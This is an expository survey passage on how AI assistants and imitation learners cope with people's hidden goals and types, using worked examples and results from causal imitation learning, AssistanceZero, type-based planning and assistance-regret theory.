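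If nobody is available to answer, the imitator can instead practise until its behaviour and the reactions to it resemble those in the records. An imitator that keeps choosing the wrong shelf gets more frowns than the records show, and training can correct the difference. Both kinds of practice need an environment that reacts as the real one would, which here means people with real wishes or a good simulation of them.

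Swamy and colleagues prove that practice limits how much reward an imitator loses in the long run because of early mistakes. Its average loss, compared with the expert, is at most its eventual error multiplied by the reward lost in recovering from a mistake. For cloning, the corresponding limit adds up the errors from the whole run, and they show that the loss is that large in some problems. A practising imitator can match the expert if the history eventually reveals the hidden information and mistakes can be undone. If people at the shelves never react to what they receive, the imitator's estimate should stay at 60% however much it practises.

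In another experiment, simulated robots learned to run at a target speed that only the expert knew. Clones that saw the last five steps of history performed worse on average than clones that saw only the current step. Imitators trained with DAgger didn't suffer this sharp decline, and history eventually helped them predict the expert's actions. The experiment had only four training runs for each method, but the result agrees with the theory.

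*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a related mistake where the hidden type is the player's skill. In its card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and everything else loses. The records come from people who played at random. Two thirds of the winners began with a heart, because few players who began with a diamond chose two more. A model that imitates winners therefore begins with a heart two thirds of the time, even though it would always follow a first diamond with two more, and it wins only two thirds of its games.

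Suppose the developer retrains the model on its own games. Half of the winning games now begin with a diamond, so the retrained model begins with a diamond half the time and wins three quarters of its games. Each further round doubles the odds of starting with a diamond. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to optimal play in their formal setting and also removes the kind of delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe. The developer has to know which games the model won, so this is a form of learning from reward.

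### Clustering demonstrations

Another approach is to give the model explicit types. One standard method sorts records into clusters and learns a policy for each:

1. Choose the number of types, and guess each type's share and policy.
2. For each person's record, use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each type produced it.
3. Re-estimate the shares and policies, counting each record towards each type in proportion to these probabilities.
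4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose the first guess is that half of people point left with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.4. Someone who points left, left and then right is 57% likely to belong to the first group, so their record counts as 0.57 of a record for that group and 0.43 for the other.

In 2014 Nikolaidis and colleagues used clustering to help robots share a task with people. They grouped demonstrated sequences of actions into types and used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward for each type. The robot could then estimate a new user's type while working with them.

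Unlike a clone of the marginal policy, a system that models each type separately can leave out its own actions when it uses Bayes' rule to infer the person's type. But the clusters are only as good as the developer's assumptions about the number of types and about habits.

### Latent-variable models

A fixed list of types is too crude when people differ in many ways at once. A latent-variable model replaces the list with a set of numbers, z, that can take any value. Developers often train such models by variational inference, using two neural networks. An encoder reads a person's record and produces a probability distribution q over z, while a decoder predicts the person's actions from z. Training maximises

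E_q[log π(actions | z)] − KL(q ‖ p).

The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second penalises the encoder for moving q away from a fixed prior p, with KL measuring the distance between them. The whole expression is never greater than the log probability the model gives to the actions, so raising it tends to improve the model's fit.

Good predictions don't show that z represents the person's type. A decoder that also receives the full history can learn the marginal policy and ignore z. Its predictions are then as good as any model's can be, and the penalty is zero, so using z would not lower the training loss. The developer can prevent this by hiding the person's earlier actions from the decoder, but that assumes that people have no habits.

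The method of Vuorio and colleagues gets round this by learning about the hidden variable from how the environment responds. It has four steps:

1. The imitator explores the environment, and records what happens.
2. An encoder learns to infer the hidden variable from these responses.
3. The encoder estimates the hidden variable in each expert demonstration, and a policy learns to predict the expert's actions from the situation and that estimate.
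4. When the imitator takes over, the encoder updates its estimate from the environment's responses, and the policy acts on it.

In the smile example, the encoder would infer what people want from how they react to each item. The developer wouldn't need to question the demonstrators during training, but the imitator would have to fetch some unwanted items while exploring. Vuorio and colleagues report that their method outperformed ordinary cloning and inverse reinforcement learning on several control tasks.

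Exploration is provably unnecessary if there are infinitely many demonstrations, each infinitely long, and every action occurs infinitely often in every situation. A learner could then work out how each recorded person points and how they react to each item. With a new person, it would give most weight to the recorded people whose reactions were similar to that person's, and copy how they pointed. It would have to ignore its own pointing when choosing these weights. Real demonstrations are short, and careful people rarely ask for things they don't want, so their records contain little about how they would react to those things.

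### Recording or assigning the goal

The most direct solution is to collect data in which the type is known. A researcher could tell half the volunteers to get the left item and the other half to get the right one. If 90% of the first group and 15% of the second point left, pointing depends on the goal, and the researcher has measured the type-conditioned policy.

The researcher could instead ask people what they already want. This would make the goals more realistic, but it relies on honest answers, and people who want different things may also differ in skill or habits. Assigning goals at random removes such differences on average, but people may pursue an assigned goal differently from their own, for example by pointing more carefully than they would at home.

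*AssistanceZero* used assigned goals to model people building houses in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft. Five volunteers produced 18 recorded sessions. In each, the game showed the volunteer a transparent blueprint of a house to fill in with blocks, so the developers knew every builder's goal, although features such as skill remained hidden. In half of the sessions, an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint.

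The researchers compared eight models of the builders. Two pursued the goal as efficiently as they could, three were behaviour clones, and three combined a clone with planning towards the goal, a method called piKL. The table shows both efficient models, plus the clone and the piKL model that were trained on all 18 sessions. It gives each model's average loss when predicting people who built alone.

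| Human model | Prediction loss | House finished after 10 minutes | House finished after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning with planning (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Behaviour clone | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| Clone with planning (piKL) | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The clone was the best at predicting a real person's next action, but it built much more slowly than people did. The developers attribute this to small errors that accumulate. After misplacing a block, the clone is in a situation the volunteers rarely met, so its next action is more likely to be wrong too. This can happen even when the clone has all the information the person had, so it is a different problem from delusion. Planning corrected most of the problem but made the clone's predictions slightly less accurate.

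Memory also improved the clone. Its loss was 2.13 without the network component that carries information forward from earlier steps, and 2.40 when it wasn't given the builder's previous action. The developers suggest that memory can help a single model represent people of different skill. Memory could equally be capturing habits, and the equivalence proof implies that we can't tell which from the loss.

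They then trained an assistant with each human model. Those trained with the two efficient models did worst when tested with other human models, while those trained with piKL generally did best. The final assistant trained with a simulated piKL builder. The developers compared it with two imitators:

- **The predictor** learned from 10,000 sessions that a behaviour clone had generated, with the blueprint removed. It acted only when it was confident about what the builder would do next.
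- **The fine-tuned predictor** received further training on the experienced player's actions as a helper.

All three worked with the simulated piKL builder on 1,000 houses:

| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predictor | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned predictor | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

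The predictor had learned a marginal policy and was acting in the builder's place, so its poor result fits the theory. The experiment doesn't show whether delusion was the cause, since the predictor may have been unsure what to build. The comparison also favoured AssistanceZero, which had trained with the same simulated builder, while the fine-tuned predictor had learned from only about nine sessions of human help.

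A study with real people is therefore more informative. Each of 16 participants built a house once for practice and then four more times in varying order: alone, with the fine-tuned predictor, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. On a five-point scale, they rated the predictor's helpfulness 1.7, AssistanceZero's 3.1 and the human's 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants particularly liked that after they removed one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant removed similar ones.

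The result shows that a human model learned from five people can help train a useful assistant for others. But every participant followed a precise, assigned blueprint, so the data contain no examples of people who start with only a vague idea of what they want and change their mind as they build, as someone designing their own house may do.

### When cloning earns what the person earned

A developer who can't record people's goals may still want to know whether a clone will do as well as the people it copies. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2020) gives an exact condition for this, using a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects.

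In one example, a drone films motorway traffic from above. Drivers decide whether to accelerate partly by watching the tail lights of the car in front, which the footage doesn't show. In a simple version, the right action depends on the lights, and drivers always choose it. A clone that matches how often drivers accelerate at each speed and distance chooses the right action only half the time.

To apply the condition, the developer draws the diagram and deletes every arrow that leaves the action. Any remaining connection between the action and the reward must come from something else that influences both. The developer then looks for a set of observed variables that blocks every such connection. If one exists, a clone that uses those variables will earn the same average reward as the person. If none exists, the diagram and the records can't guarantee that any imitator will. Zhang and colleagues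 add that the particular numbers in the records sometimes make imitation possible even then.

The motorway example fails this test because the tail lights affect both the driver's action and its reward. If they affected only the action, the clone would pass, because reacting to them would bring no benefit.

In the shelves example, the result of the test depends on whether people point at what they want. Suppose that wishes change every time and the helper fetches whatever the person points at. If people point at what they want, their type affects both the pointing and the reward, so a clone fails the test. The people earn 1 on average, and the clone earns 0.52. If pointing is a ritual that ignores the type, pointing and reward are connected only because pointing affects the reward. The clone then passes the test and earns 0.52, as the people do. The records are the same in both cases, so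 the developer needs something other than behaviour data to choose the diagram.

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) extends this approach to inverse reinforcement learning. If the developer knows enough about the form of the reward, an imitator may do better than the person it learned from.

### Causes that no one sees

Some hidden influences on behaviour are unknown even to the person. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) distinguishes these from influences that the expert can see but the imitator can't. In its example, airline staff set profit margins using their knowledge of seasons and upcoming events, which is part of their private type and is missing from the records. Ticket prices also vary with operating costs, which aren't part of that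 type because the staff don't know them when they set the margin.

An imitator should try to infer what the staff knew, but it should not copy the effect of the costs. Suppose a rise in fuel costs pushes up prices for two weeks. Sales fall in the first week, and prices are still high in the second. A clone would learn that experts charge more after poor sales, although they never chose to.

Shao and colleagues separate the two influences with a technique from econometrics called an instrumental variable. An instrument is something that affects the situation but has no connection with the unwanted noise. If the effects of a cost shock last for fewer than k steps, the history from k steps ago can't depend on the current shock. The method therefore looks for a policy whose errors can't be predicted from that older history:

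E[a_t − π(h_t) | h_{t−k}] = 0.

π(h_t) is the average action that the expert intends, given the history. The method assumes that the noise is added to the intended action and that the developer knows k or an upper limit for it. A larger k makes older history less informative about the current situation and the policy harder to estimate. Even when the method works, it recovers an average over what the expert might have known, so it does not identify the type.

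### A different mix of types

A clone may also be used in a population where some types are more common than in its records. The resulting prediction errors often shrink as the clone observes a new person. Suppose a clone trained on the people who point left 90% or 15% of the time, depending on what they want, is moved to the workplace where only 30% want the left item. It will first predict a 60% chance that a user points left, when the correct figure is 37.5%. After the user has pointed left three times, it will predict 89.8%, and the correct figure is 89.2%.

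Standing in for people is harder, even if the system can see what each new user wants. Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021), in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, study imitators that know the type when they act but learn from records that omit it. Suppose that people either always point at the item they want or always point at the shelf they want the helper to leave alone:

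| Rule | Share pointing left if 60% want the left item | Share pointing left if 40% want the left item |
|---|---|---|
| Point at the wanted item | 60% | 40% |
| Point at the other item | 40% | 60% |

In the records, 60% of people point left. If the developer knows that 60% of them wanted the left item, only the first rule fits. If the developer doesn't know how many wanted it, the second rule fits just as well, because the share may have been only 40%. A developer who assumes that the recorded people resemble the new users could choose the wrong rule, and the imitator would then point at the wrong shelf every time.

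Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that when there are at least as many types as actions, and the type doesn't affect how the situation changes, two different policies could have produced the same records. One of them could be the best possible policy for one reward and the worst possible for another. Without information about the share of each type or about the reward, no amount of data will show which policy to copy.

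If the reward doesn't depend on the type, any policy that fits the records is optimal, provided that every type among the new users also appears in the records. The type can also affect how the situation changes, for example through smiles and frowns, which help the learner work out who wanted what. Tennenholtz and colleagues show that a learner with access to the reward can safely use demonstrations even when the shares of each type have changed.

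### Language models as simulated people

A language model learns to predict the next word in text by many authors, so it is a kind of behaviour clone. The text only partly reveals each author's type, which consists of their goals, beliefs and knowledge.

A language model trained on human text can treat its own guesses as evidence, an error called delusion. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that has no information about who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The people who wrote the training text usually had some reason to name an author, so the model may repeat the name with more confidence after writing it once. Douglas and colleagues argue that further training on a model's own outputs, which is part of how developers turn language models into assistants, can reduce the problem. Their experiments used small models and simple games, so they don't show how large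 the effect is in a commercial assistant.

Developers may also want language models to play the part of users. *AssistanceZero* proposes giving a language model a task description, telling it to act as a person with that task, and training an assistant to help it. Here too, the developer assigns the goal and so knows the type. But the assistant would learn how the language model acts on that goal, and people with the same goal might ask for help differently.

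How accurate a simulation needs to be depends on its use. A model only has to match the population average to forecast how many people will choose the left item. If it is used to train an assistant that learns about its user over time, it also has to reproduce how one person's choices relate to each other. If 60% of people always choose left and the rest always choose right, a simulator that chooses left with 60% probability each time, regardless of earlier choices, matches the average. But an assistant trained with it would learn that a user's earlier choices don't help predict later ones.

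It is harder still for a model to stand in for a particular person. A developer can test this by giving the model some of a person's earlier choices and checking its predictions against their later ones. The model can't be expected to predict every choice, because people aren't perfectly consistent. Suppose people point left either 90% or 15% of the time, depending on what they want. Even a model given each person's type would be right only 88% of the time, while one that always predicted the most common choice would be right 60% of the time. A model therefore has to score well above 60% before its accuracy is evidence that it has learned anything about the individual.

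## Learning through interaction and reward

An assistant that works with people sees more of their actions than one that learns from a fixed set of records, but the extra actions can't show whether a hidden type influenced them. A reward that depends on the type can help show this because it gives indirect evidence of the type.

### What a reward reveals

Suppose an assistant at the shelves fetches whatever the person points at and learns after each fetch whether it earned 1 or 0, with the person's wish changing every round. If people always point at what they want, the assistant earns 1 every time. If their pointing is independent of what they want, it earns 1 only 52% of the time, so its first failure should come after about two rounds. That failure rules out the theory that people always point at what they want. A success is weaker evidence, multiplying the odds in favour of that theory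 by only 1/0.52, or about 1.9, though ten successes in a row multiply them by nearly 700.

One failure doesn't show that pointing is meaningless, because people may point at what they want most of the time. To measure how closely the two are related, the assistant needs the average reward from copying, R. Let x be the chance that someone who wants the left item points left, and y the chance that someone who wants the right item does. If 60% of people want the left item and 60% point left, then

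- 0.6x + 0.4y = 0.6
- 0.6x + 0.4(1 − y) = R

Adding the equations gives x = (R + 0.2) / 1.2. If the average reward is 0.52, x and y are both 60%, so pointing is unrelated to wishes. If it is 0.88, x is 90% and y is 15%. If it is 0.2, x is 33⅓% and y is 100%. The average reward therefore distinguishes these policies, which behaviour data could never do.

The assistant doesn't need to know in advance how many people want the left item. With two shelves, a reward of 1 shows that the person wanted the item the assistant fetched, and a reward of 0 shows that they wanted the other one. With ten shelves, a reward of 0 rules out one item and leaves nine, so the assistant may have to try several responses to the same gesture, disappointing the person with some of them.

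All this depends on the reward varying with the type. Much of what developers call reward is something a person does, such as pressing a thumbs-up button. By the equivalence proof, a developer can't tell from button presses alone whether someone liked the result or was being polite, so treating the presses as rewards means assuming that they reflect what people want. A sensor that measures how much energy a walker uses avoids this assumption, but its designer still has to assume that the walker wants to save energy.

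### Learning which type a person is

One common approach is to list some possible types and work out which of them fits the person. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *On Convergence and Optimality of Best-Response Learning with Policy Types*, analyse an algorithm of this kind:

1. A designer lists the possible types and writes down a complete policy for each.
2. After each of the person's actions, the assistant updates the probability of each type.
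3. The assistant calculates the expected payoff of each action open to it, averaging over the types and looking several steps ahead, and takes the best one.

The standard way to update the probability of each type is to multiply together the chances that a person of that type would have taken each observed action. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy call the result the product posterior. They prove that the assistant's predictions of behaviour eventually become accurate if the person's type never changes and every possible type is on the list with a positive starting probability.

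The assistant can predict a person's behaviour accurately and still be wrong about their type. If two types on its list always produce the same behaviour, no observation will change their relative odds, as with any observationally equivalent models.

The product posterior also fails if types change. Suppose a person's wish can change each time and they always point at what they want. Once they have pointed both ways, neither "always points left" nor "always points right" fits the whole record. Both types then have probability zero, so normalising the posterior would require dividing by zero.

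Adding the chances instead of multiplying them avoids this. The sum posterior would settle on the correct shares in that example, but it makes mistakes when types behave alike or act with some noise. Suppose one type wants the left item and points left 90% of the time, while the other wants the right item and points left 15% of the time. If a person always belongs to the first type, each action adds on average 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, to the total for the first type, and 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.85, or 0.22, to the total for the second. The assistant's confidence in the correct type will therefore settle at 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.22), or 79%, while the product posterior would approach 100%.

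Albrecht and Ramamoorthy prove that the sum posterior converges to the correct shares, whether types are permanent or changing, if two measures shrink to zero over time: how often different types choose the same action, and how randomly each type acts. Few real people would meet these conditions. A designer therefore has to choose an updating rule partly by assuming how long a person's type lasts.

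### When the true type is missing

Both convergence results assume that the list includes the person's true type. Suppose the list contains the same two types, but the person always wants the right item and points left 90% of the time because they think pointing marks the shelf to leave alone. An assistant that learns only from pointing will become almost certain that the person wants the left item, and will keep fetching the wrong one.

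If this assistant uses rewards to update its probabilities, its first failure shows that the person wants the right-hand item, and it will fetch correctly from then on. It will still expect the person to point to that item 85% of the time, and will still usually be wrong about that. A list of types can therefore be good enough for the task even if it describes behaviour badly.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy study how inaccurate the assistant's list of possible types can be before it fails to complete its task. They do not examine whether the assistant earns the highest possible payoff. They characterise an adequate list using probabilistic bisimulation, a formal way of checking whether two random processes match step by step. Existing algorithms can perform this check.

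### Planning with uncertain types

Recent systems combine type-based learning with reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Collaboration via Probabilistic Intent Inference*, Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2025) study jobs made up of known subtasks, where the person's type is the subtask they are working towards. The assistant watches the person's movements and assumes that they take the best step towards their subtask with probability q, and otherwise pick at random from all possible steps, including the best one. With two possible steps and q = 0.8, they would take the best one 90% of the time.

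Lin and colleagues prove that the assistant can base its decisions on a short summary: where it and the person are, which subtasks are finished, and how likely the person is to be working towards each unfinished one. This lets the assistant learn by ordinary reinforcement learning with simulated people, and then help real people without any feedback. However, the simulated people plan as if they were alone, so the assistant may misjudge a real person who leaves a subtask for it to do.

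An assistant that advises people needs to predict what they will do with its advice. Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, give an example with two steps. Going left at the start earns 0.5 and ends the task. Going right leads to a second choice, where right earns 1 and left loses 1. An inexperienced user would go left at the start and earn 0.5, but would choose at random if they ever reached the second step. An assistant that always suggests the best action for the task will suggest going right twice. If the user accepts each suggestion with probability p, they earn on average

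(1 − p)/2 + p².

This is less than 0.5 unless p is above one half. Someone who takes the advice a quarter of the time earns about 0.44, so they would be better off with no assistant.

Dieckow and Murena's assistant keeps probabilities for how the user behaves and how readily they accept advice, and uses these to plan its suggestions. In a simulated navigation task where users accepted at most 30% of suggestions, it clearly outperformed an assistant that always suggested the best action, and matched one that knew the user's true parameters. In a separate robustness test, an assistant did worst when it greatly overestimated how often users accepted its suggestions. The simulations used a toy environment, and no real people took part.

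These methods can work without rewards once deployed because the designer has already specified how each type behaves and what it wants. *Towards Deployment of Robust Cooperative AI Agents* (Ghosh, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2020) studies an assistant that receives rewards during training but sees only the user's actions afterwards. The paper proves that a policy that doesn't adapt to its user can do arbitrarily badly. Its method prepares a good policy for each of many types, estimates a new user's type from their actions, and uses the policy for the nearest type.

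If the estimated type is wrong by ε, the assistant loses at most

εcr / (1 − γ) + I√(2bε) r / (1 − γ)².

Here r is the largest possible reward per step, and γ is the weight given to the next step's reward relative to the current one. c and b measure how quickly rewards and behaviour change with the type, and I measures how much the user's actions affect what happens next. The guarantee is weak when γ is close to 1. With γ = 0.99, and I and b equal to 1, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss unless ε is below 0.00005.

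### Policies that name no types

An assistant can also learn to help without a list of possible types. For example, it can repeat a fetch that earned a reward and switch shelves after a failure. If there are two shelves and the person's wish never changes, this rule fails at most once. Similarly, a neural network can take the whole history as input and learn from reward what to do next.

In principle, a policy that reads the history can take any action that a type-based planner would take, because the planner also calculates its probabilities for each type from the history. If the mix of types changes, the designer of a type-based assistant can simply update the share of each type, while a policy without explicit types may need to learn from the new people.

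*Training an Interactive Helper* (2019) trains a helper without showing it any rewards. In its simulated foraging tasks, only another agent knows which objects to collect, and the helper must infer this from that agent's behaviour. The two agents learn together, with the informed one standing in for a person. This avoids having to specify a human policy, but the agents may develop signals that real people wouldn't use.

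The best direct comparison of explicit and black-box human models among these works is an early one. Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, simulated a robot car that needed to move into the left lane ahead of a human driver, because trucks blocked the other two lanes. To do well, it had to predict that the driver would make room. They compared three approaches:

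- **Theory of mind:** the robot assumes that the driver maximises a reward made up of known features, such as progress and distance from other cars, and learns how much weight the driver gives to each.
- **Black-box model:** a neural network learns to predict the driver's actions without assuming that the driver has goals.
- **No human model:** the robot learns directly which of its own actions earn rewards.

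When its assumptions were correct, the theory-of-mind approach needed the least data and could learn from recordings of the driver reacting to other cars. The black-box model didn't improve with these recordings, or even with data from its own driving. It improved only when its training data included examples of the best manoeuvre, which a real robot wouldn't yet have learned.

The theory-of-mind model also did surprisingly well when its assumptions were wrong, partly by luck. It didn't always predict better than the black-box model, but its errors happened to suit a robot that planned only a few steps ahead. In an earlier version of the task, most wrong predictions still led to the right plan. The drivers were simulated and the neural network was small, so the experiment can't show how much explicit goals would help a modern system trained on far more data. It does show that a black-box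 model can fail because its data lack the right situations, however many examples it has. The simulated builder used to train *AssistanceZero* later combined the two approaches.

### The cost of learning about types

Even with rewards, learning to help several types of people can take an impractical amount of experience. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021), in *RL for Latent MDPs*, study this problem using Markov decision processes, in which the current situation and action determine the probabilities of the next situation and reward. A latent version contains M different processes. One is chosen at the start of each episode, and the learner isn't told which. If each episode is a session with a new person, the processes correspond to M types of people who react differently to the assistant.

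Kwon and colleagues prove that for some problems of this kind, finding a policy within ε of the best requires a number of episodes that grows at least as fast as

(SA/M)^M / ε²,

where S is the number of situations and A is the number of actions. Their proof uses something like a combination lock. The assistant must take M correct actions in a row, and only one type of person pays out when it does. Every wrong sequence earns nothing and gives no clue about which actions were right.

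The number of types, M, has a large effect because it is the exponent in (SA/M)^M. With 100 combinations of situation and action, the expression equals 2,500 for two types, 3.2 million for five and 10 billion for ten. This is a worst case, and people rarely respond only to one exact sequence of actions, as a combination lock does. But it means that no method can work quickly for every set of types.

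The assistant can avoid this difficulty by learning each person's type after the session, for example from a truthful answer to a question about what they wanted. Kwon and colleagues show that its total shortfall then grows only with the square root of the number of actions it takes, and no longer grows exponentially with the number of types.

An assistant can also infer the type if the types are different enough. Kwon and colleagues assume that for any two types, in any situation and after any action by the assistant, the probabilities of what happens next differ in total by at least δ. If the sessions are long enough and the assistant starts with a roughly correct model of each type, it achieves the same square-root rate as an assistant that is told the type. The required session length grows with 1/δ⁴, so halving δ makes it 16 times as long.

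The separation condition is demanding because it must hold for every action the assistant can take. It fails, for example, if the assistant can stand still and nobody reacts. Performance also depended on the starting model in simulations with seven types. An assistant that began with a good model did as well as one that learned the true type after each session, while one that began with a poor model settled on a worse policy.

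Kwon and colleagues also give a method for finding a good starting model. It requires short sequences of actions and reactions that distinguish the types, and a known way of exploring that reaches every situation. In a small test with three types, the method used a million short episodes to build the starting model and still failed when δ was below 0.2.

### Assistance regret

In the models so far, the assistant has to discover the person's policy. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study how well a person and an assistant can do when both are learning. In their repeated assistance games, the assistant learns only from the actions and rewards it sees. The person knows the type, and so can calculate what every pair of actions would have earned.

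They measure success by assistance regret. To calculate it, imagine that someone who knew every type in advance chose the best fixed pair of policies, one for the person and one for the assistant. Over T rounds, the regret is

α × (total reward from the best fixed pair) − (total reward earned),

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how demanding the comparison is. An algorithm learns successfully if its regret grows more slowly than T, because its average shortfall per round then shrinks towards zero.

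Choosing a good pair of policies is hard for two reasons. The first is that the number of pairs grows very fast with the number of types and actions. The two-shelf game has only 16 pairs of deterministic policies, but a game with ten types and ten actions for each player has 10²⁰. To avoid checking them all, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues treat the assistant's policy as a menu listing the assistant's response to each of the person's actions. Given the menu, the person can easily pick the best action for their type, so only the menu needs to be chosen.

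A new option adds less to a menu that already has many good ones. Suppose a person has k buttons, and the assistant can attach one meal to each. Because of these diminishing returns, if the assistant always adds the meal that pleases the most additional people, each choice closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best menu. After k choices, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the gap is left, which is less than 1/e, or about 37%. This greedy menu therefore pleases at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as many people as the best menu.

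The paper's algorithm uses a different method but reaches the same fraction in general. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that if RP and NP are different, as is widely conjectured in computer science, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction with regret that grows more slowly than T. This limit applies to games too large to search exhaustively, unlike the two-shelf game, where a computer can try all 16 pairs.

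The other difficulty is coordination. At the shelves, the person can point at the wanted item and have the assistant fetch it, or point at the unwanted item and have the assistant fetch the other one. Both codes work perfectly, but the two players earn nothing if they use different codes, and they still earn nothing if both then switch to match each other.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues solve this by giving the players different roles. The person computes a good pair of policies from their past preferences, follows their own half, and rarely changes plan. The assistant adapts to the person by running a separate learning algorithm for each of the person's possible actions. Each algorithm tracks which response has produced the most reward.

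If the best response changes n times, the assistant's loss grows roughly as √(Tn). The person's algorithm changes plan about √T times, so n is about √T and the loss grows roughly as √(T × √T), or T^(3/4). This explains the paper's first result, in which regret with α = 1 − 1/e grows at roughly that rate.

The players can do better if they agree on a code before they start. The person can then encode a new policy in a sequence of actions, and the assistant can adopt it at once instead of learning it by trial and error. Regret over T rounds then grows roughly as T^(1/2), and no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. Halving the average regret per round takes about four times as many rounds with the code, compared with about 16 times as many without it.

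These guarantees concern very long interactions. If the constant factors that the formulas leave out were 1, a positive reward in the two-shelf game would be guaranteed only after about 260 million rounds without a code, or about 2 million with one. Actual learning could be much faster, since the formulas give upper limits on regret.

The theory also assumes that the sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins. If preferences could depend on the players' earlier actions, an adversary could always choose the most inconvenient one. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that regret can then grow in proportion to T. With three possible preferences and only two signals, the adversary can force regret of at least T/6, even with α = 1.

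The least plausible assumption is that the person follows the prescribed algorithm. Following it requires them to remember all their past preferences, know the whole reward function, solve an optimisation problem and avoid changing their plan too often. If the person doesn't do this, the theorem no longer shows that the pair will do nearly as well as the best efficient benchmark.

The assistant's half of the algorithm is still useful with less sophisticated people. It learns from rewards, so it can find the best response to someone who always points at what they want, or to someone whose pointing is a ritual, without first deciding which kind of person it is helping.

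### Helping without inferring the goal

Many assistants have no access to rewards. An exoskeleton, for example, can observe how its wearer walks but may be unable to measure how much effort each step takes. Designers often try to infer the wearer's preferences first. *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (Isa, Ratliff and Burden, 2025) points out that such inference problems can be hard to solve and sensitive to the data, and may have no unique answer. *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play* (Isa, Burden and Ratliff, 2026) proves that a helper can reach the best outcome without learning what the person wants, if the person adapts in the right way.

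Isa (2026) describes the algorithm in a poster with the same title. Let x be the person's action and u the helper's, both of which can vary continuously. The person wants to minimise a cost f(x, u) that only they know. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. The helper commits to a simple rule for responding to the person: u = u₀ + νL(x − x₀). Here x₀ and u₀ are the latest actions, L sets the direction of the response and ν sets its strength.
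2. The person adjusts their action until the cost is about as low as they can make it under this rule.
3. The final pair of actions becomes the new starting point, and the helper chooses another rule.

Under this rule, if the person chooses x₀ again, the helper chooses u₀ again, so the person can always keep the current outcome. A person who succeeds in minimising their cost therefore never ends a step worse off than they started it. The helper lets them search in different directions by changing the rule.

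Suppose the person chooses x, the helper chooses u, and the cost is (x − 2)² + (u − 1)². Both actions start at 0, where the cost is 5. The helper first commits to u = x. The person then does best at x = 1.5, so u is also 1.5 and the cost falls to 0.5. Next, the helper commits to u = 3 − x, which also passes through the current point. The person moves to x = 2, which makes u = 1 and the cost zero. The pair reached the best outcome even though the helper observed only where the person stopped.

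In general, the proof requires the cost to change smoothly and to satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the cost slopes steeply enough wherever it is above its minimum. The person therefore can't get stuck at a point that is better only than its immediate surroundings. The helper's rules must also let the person move in directions that lower the cost. Under these conditions, the gap between the current and lowest possible cost shrinks on average by at least a fixed proportion at each step, until it reaches a floor set by the noise in the person's behaviour. A stronger response can speed up progress, but it also amplifies the noise.

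Isa and colleagues tested the method with human participants and with a reinforcement learning agent that helped balance a pole on a cart. They report that the method converged consistently. The human experiments included 80 people, ten at each starting point.

This is consistent with the proof that actions alone can't reveal whether someone acts on a hidden type. The helper never tests whether they do, because the algorithm assumes that people move towards lower costs. If someone moves out of habit, the helper will follow them wherever the habit leads. If they systematically move towards higher costs, the same procedure will make them worse off, and the helper won't be able to detect the mistake from its observations.

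### Learning by changing the situation

Isa's helper changes how it responds to help the person find a better outcome. A learner can also change its own policy to find out what someone else wants. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds to it. The leader doesn't know the follower's reward, which may conflict with its own.

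One application is wildlife protection. Suppose a ranger patrols the north of a park on half of all days, chosen at random, and the south on the rest. The poacher knows these odds but not where the ranger will be today. One kind of poacher finds both areas equally attractive, wherever the ranger is. Another kind values the area without the ranger 2 points more than the area with the ranger. Under this patrol policy, both kinds have the same expected reward in the north as in the south, so both hunt in each area half the time, and watching them for longer won't reveal any difference between them.

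Now suppose the ranger always patrols the north. The indifferent poacher still goes there half the time. If the other poacher chooses each area with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, that poacher goes north only about 12% of the time. The ranger can tell the two apart by changing the patrol, and needs to, because a patrol that deters the second poacher won't deter the indifferent one.

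Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, a leader who observes a follower's response to only one policy may be unable to find a nearly optimal strategy, even with unlimited data. Their algorithm therefore chooses policies partly to learn from the follower's responses. After K interactions, the leader's shortfall is roughly proportional to d/√K, where d is the number of features that make up the follower's reward. In the hardest games, no method can make the shortfall shrink faster than 1/√K, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving it requires about four times as many interactions.

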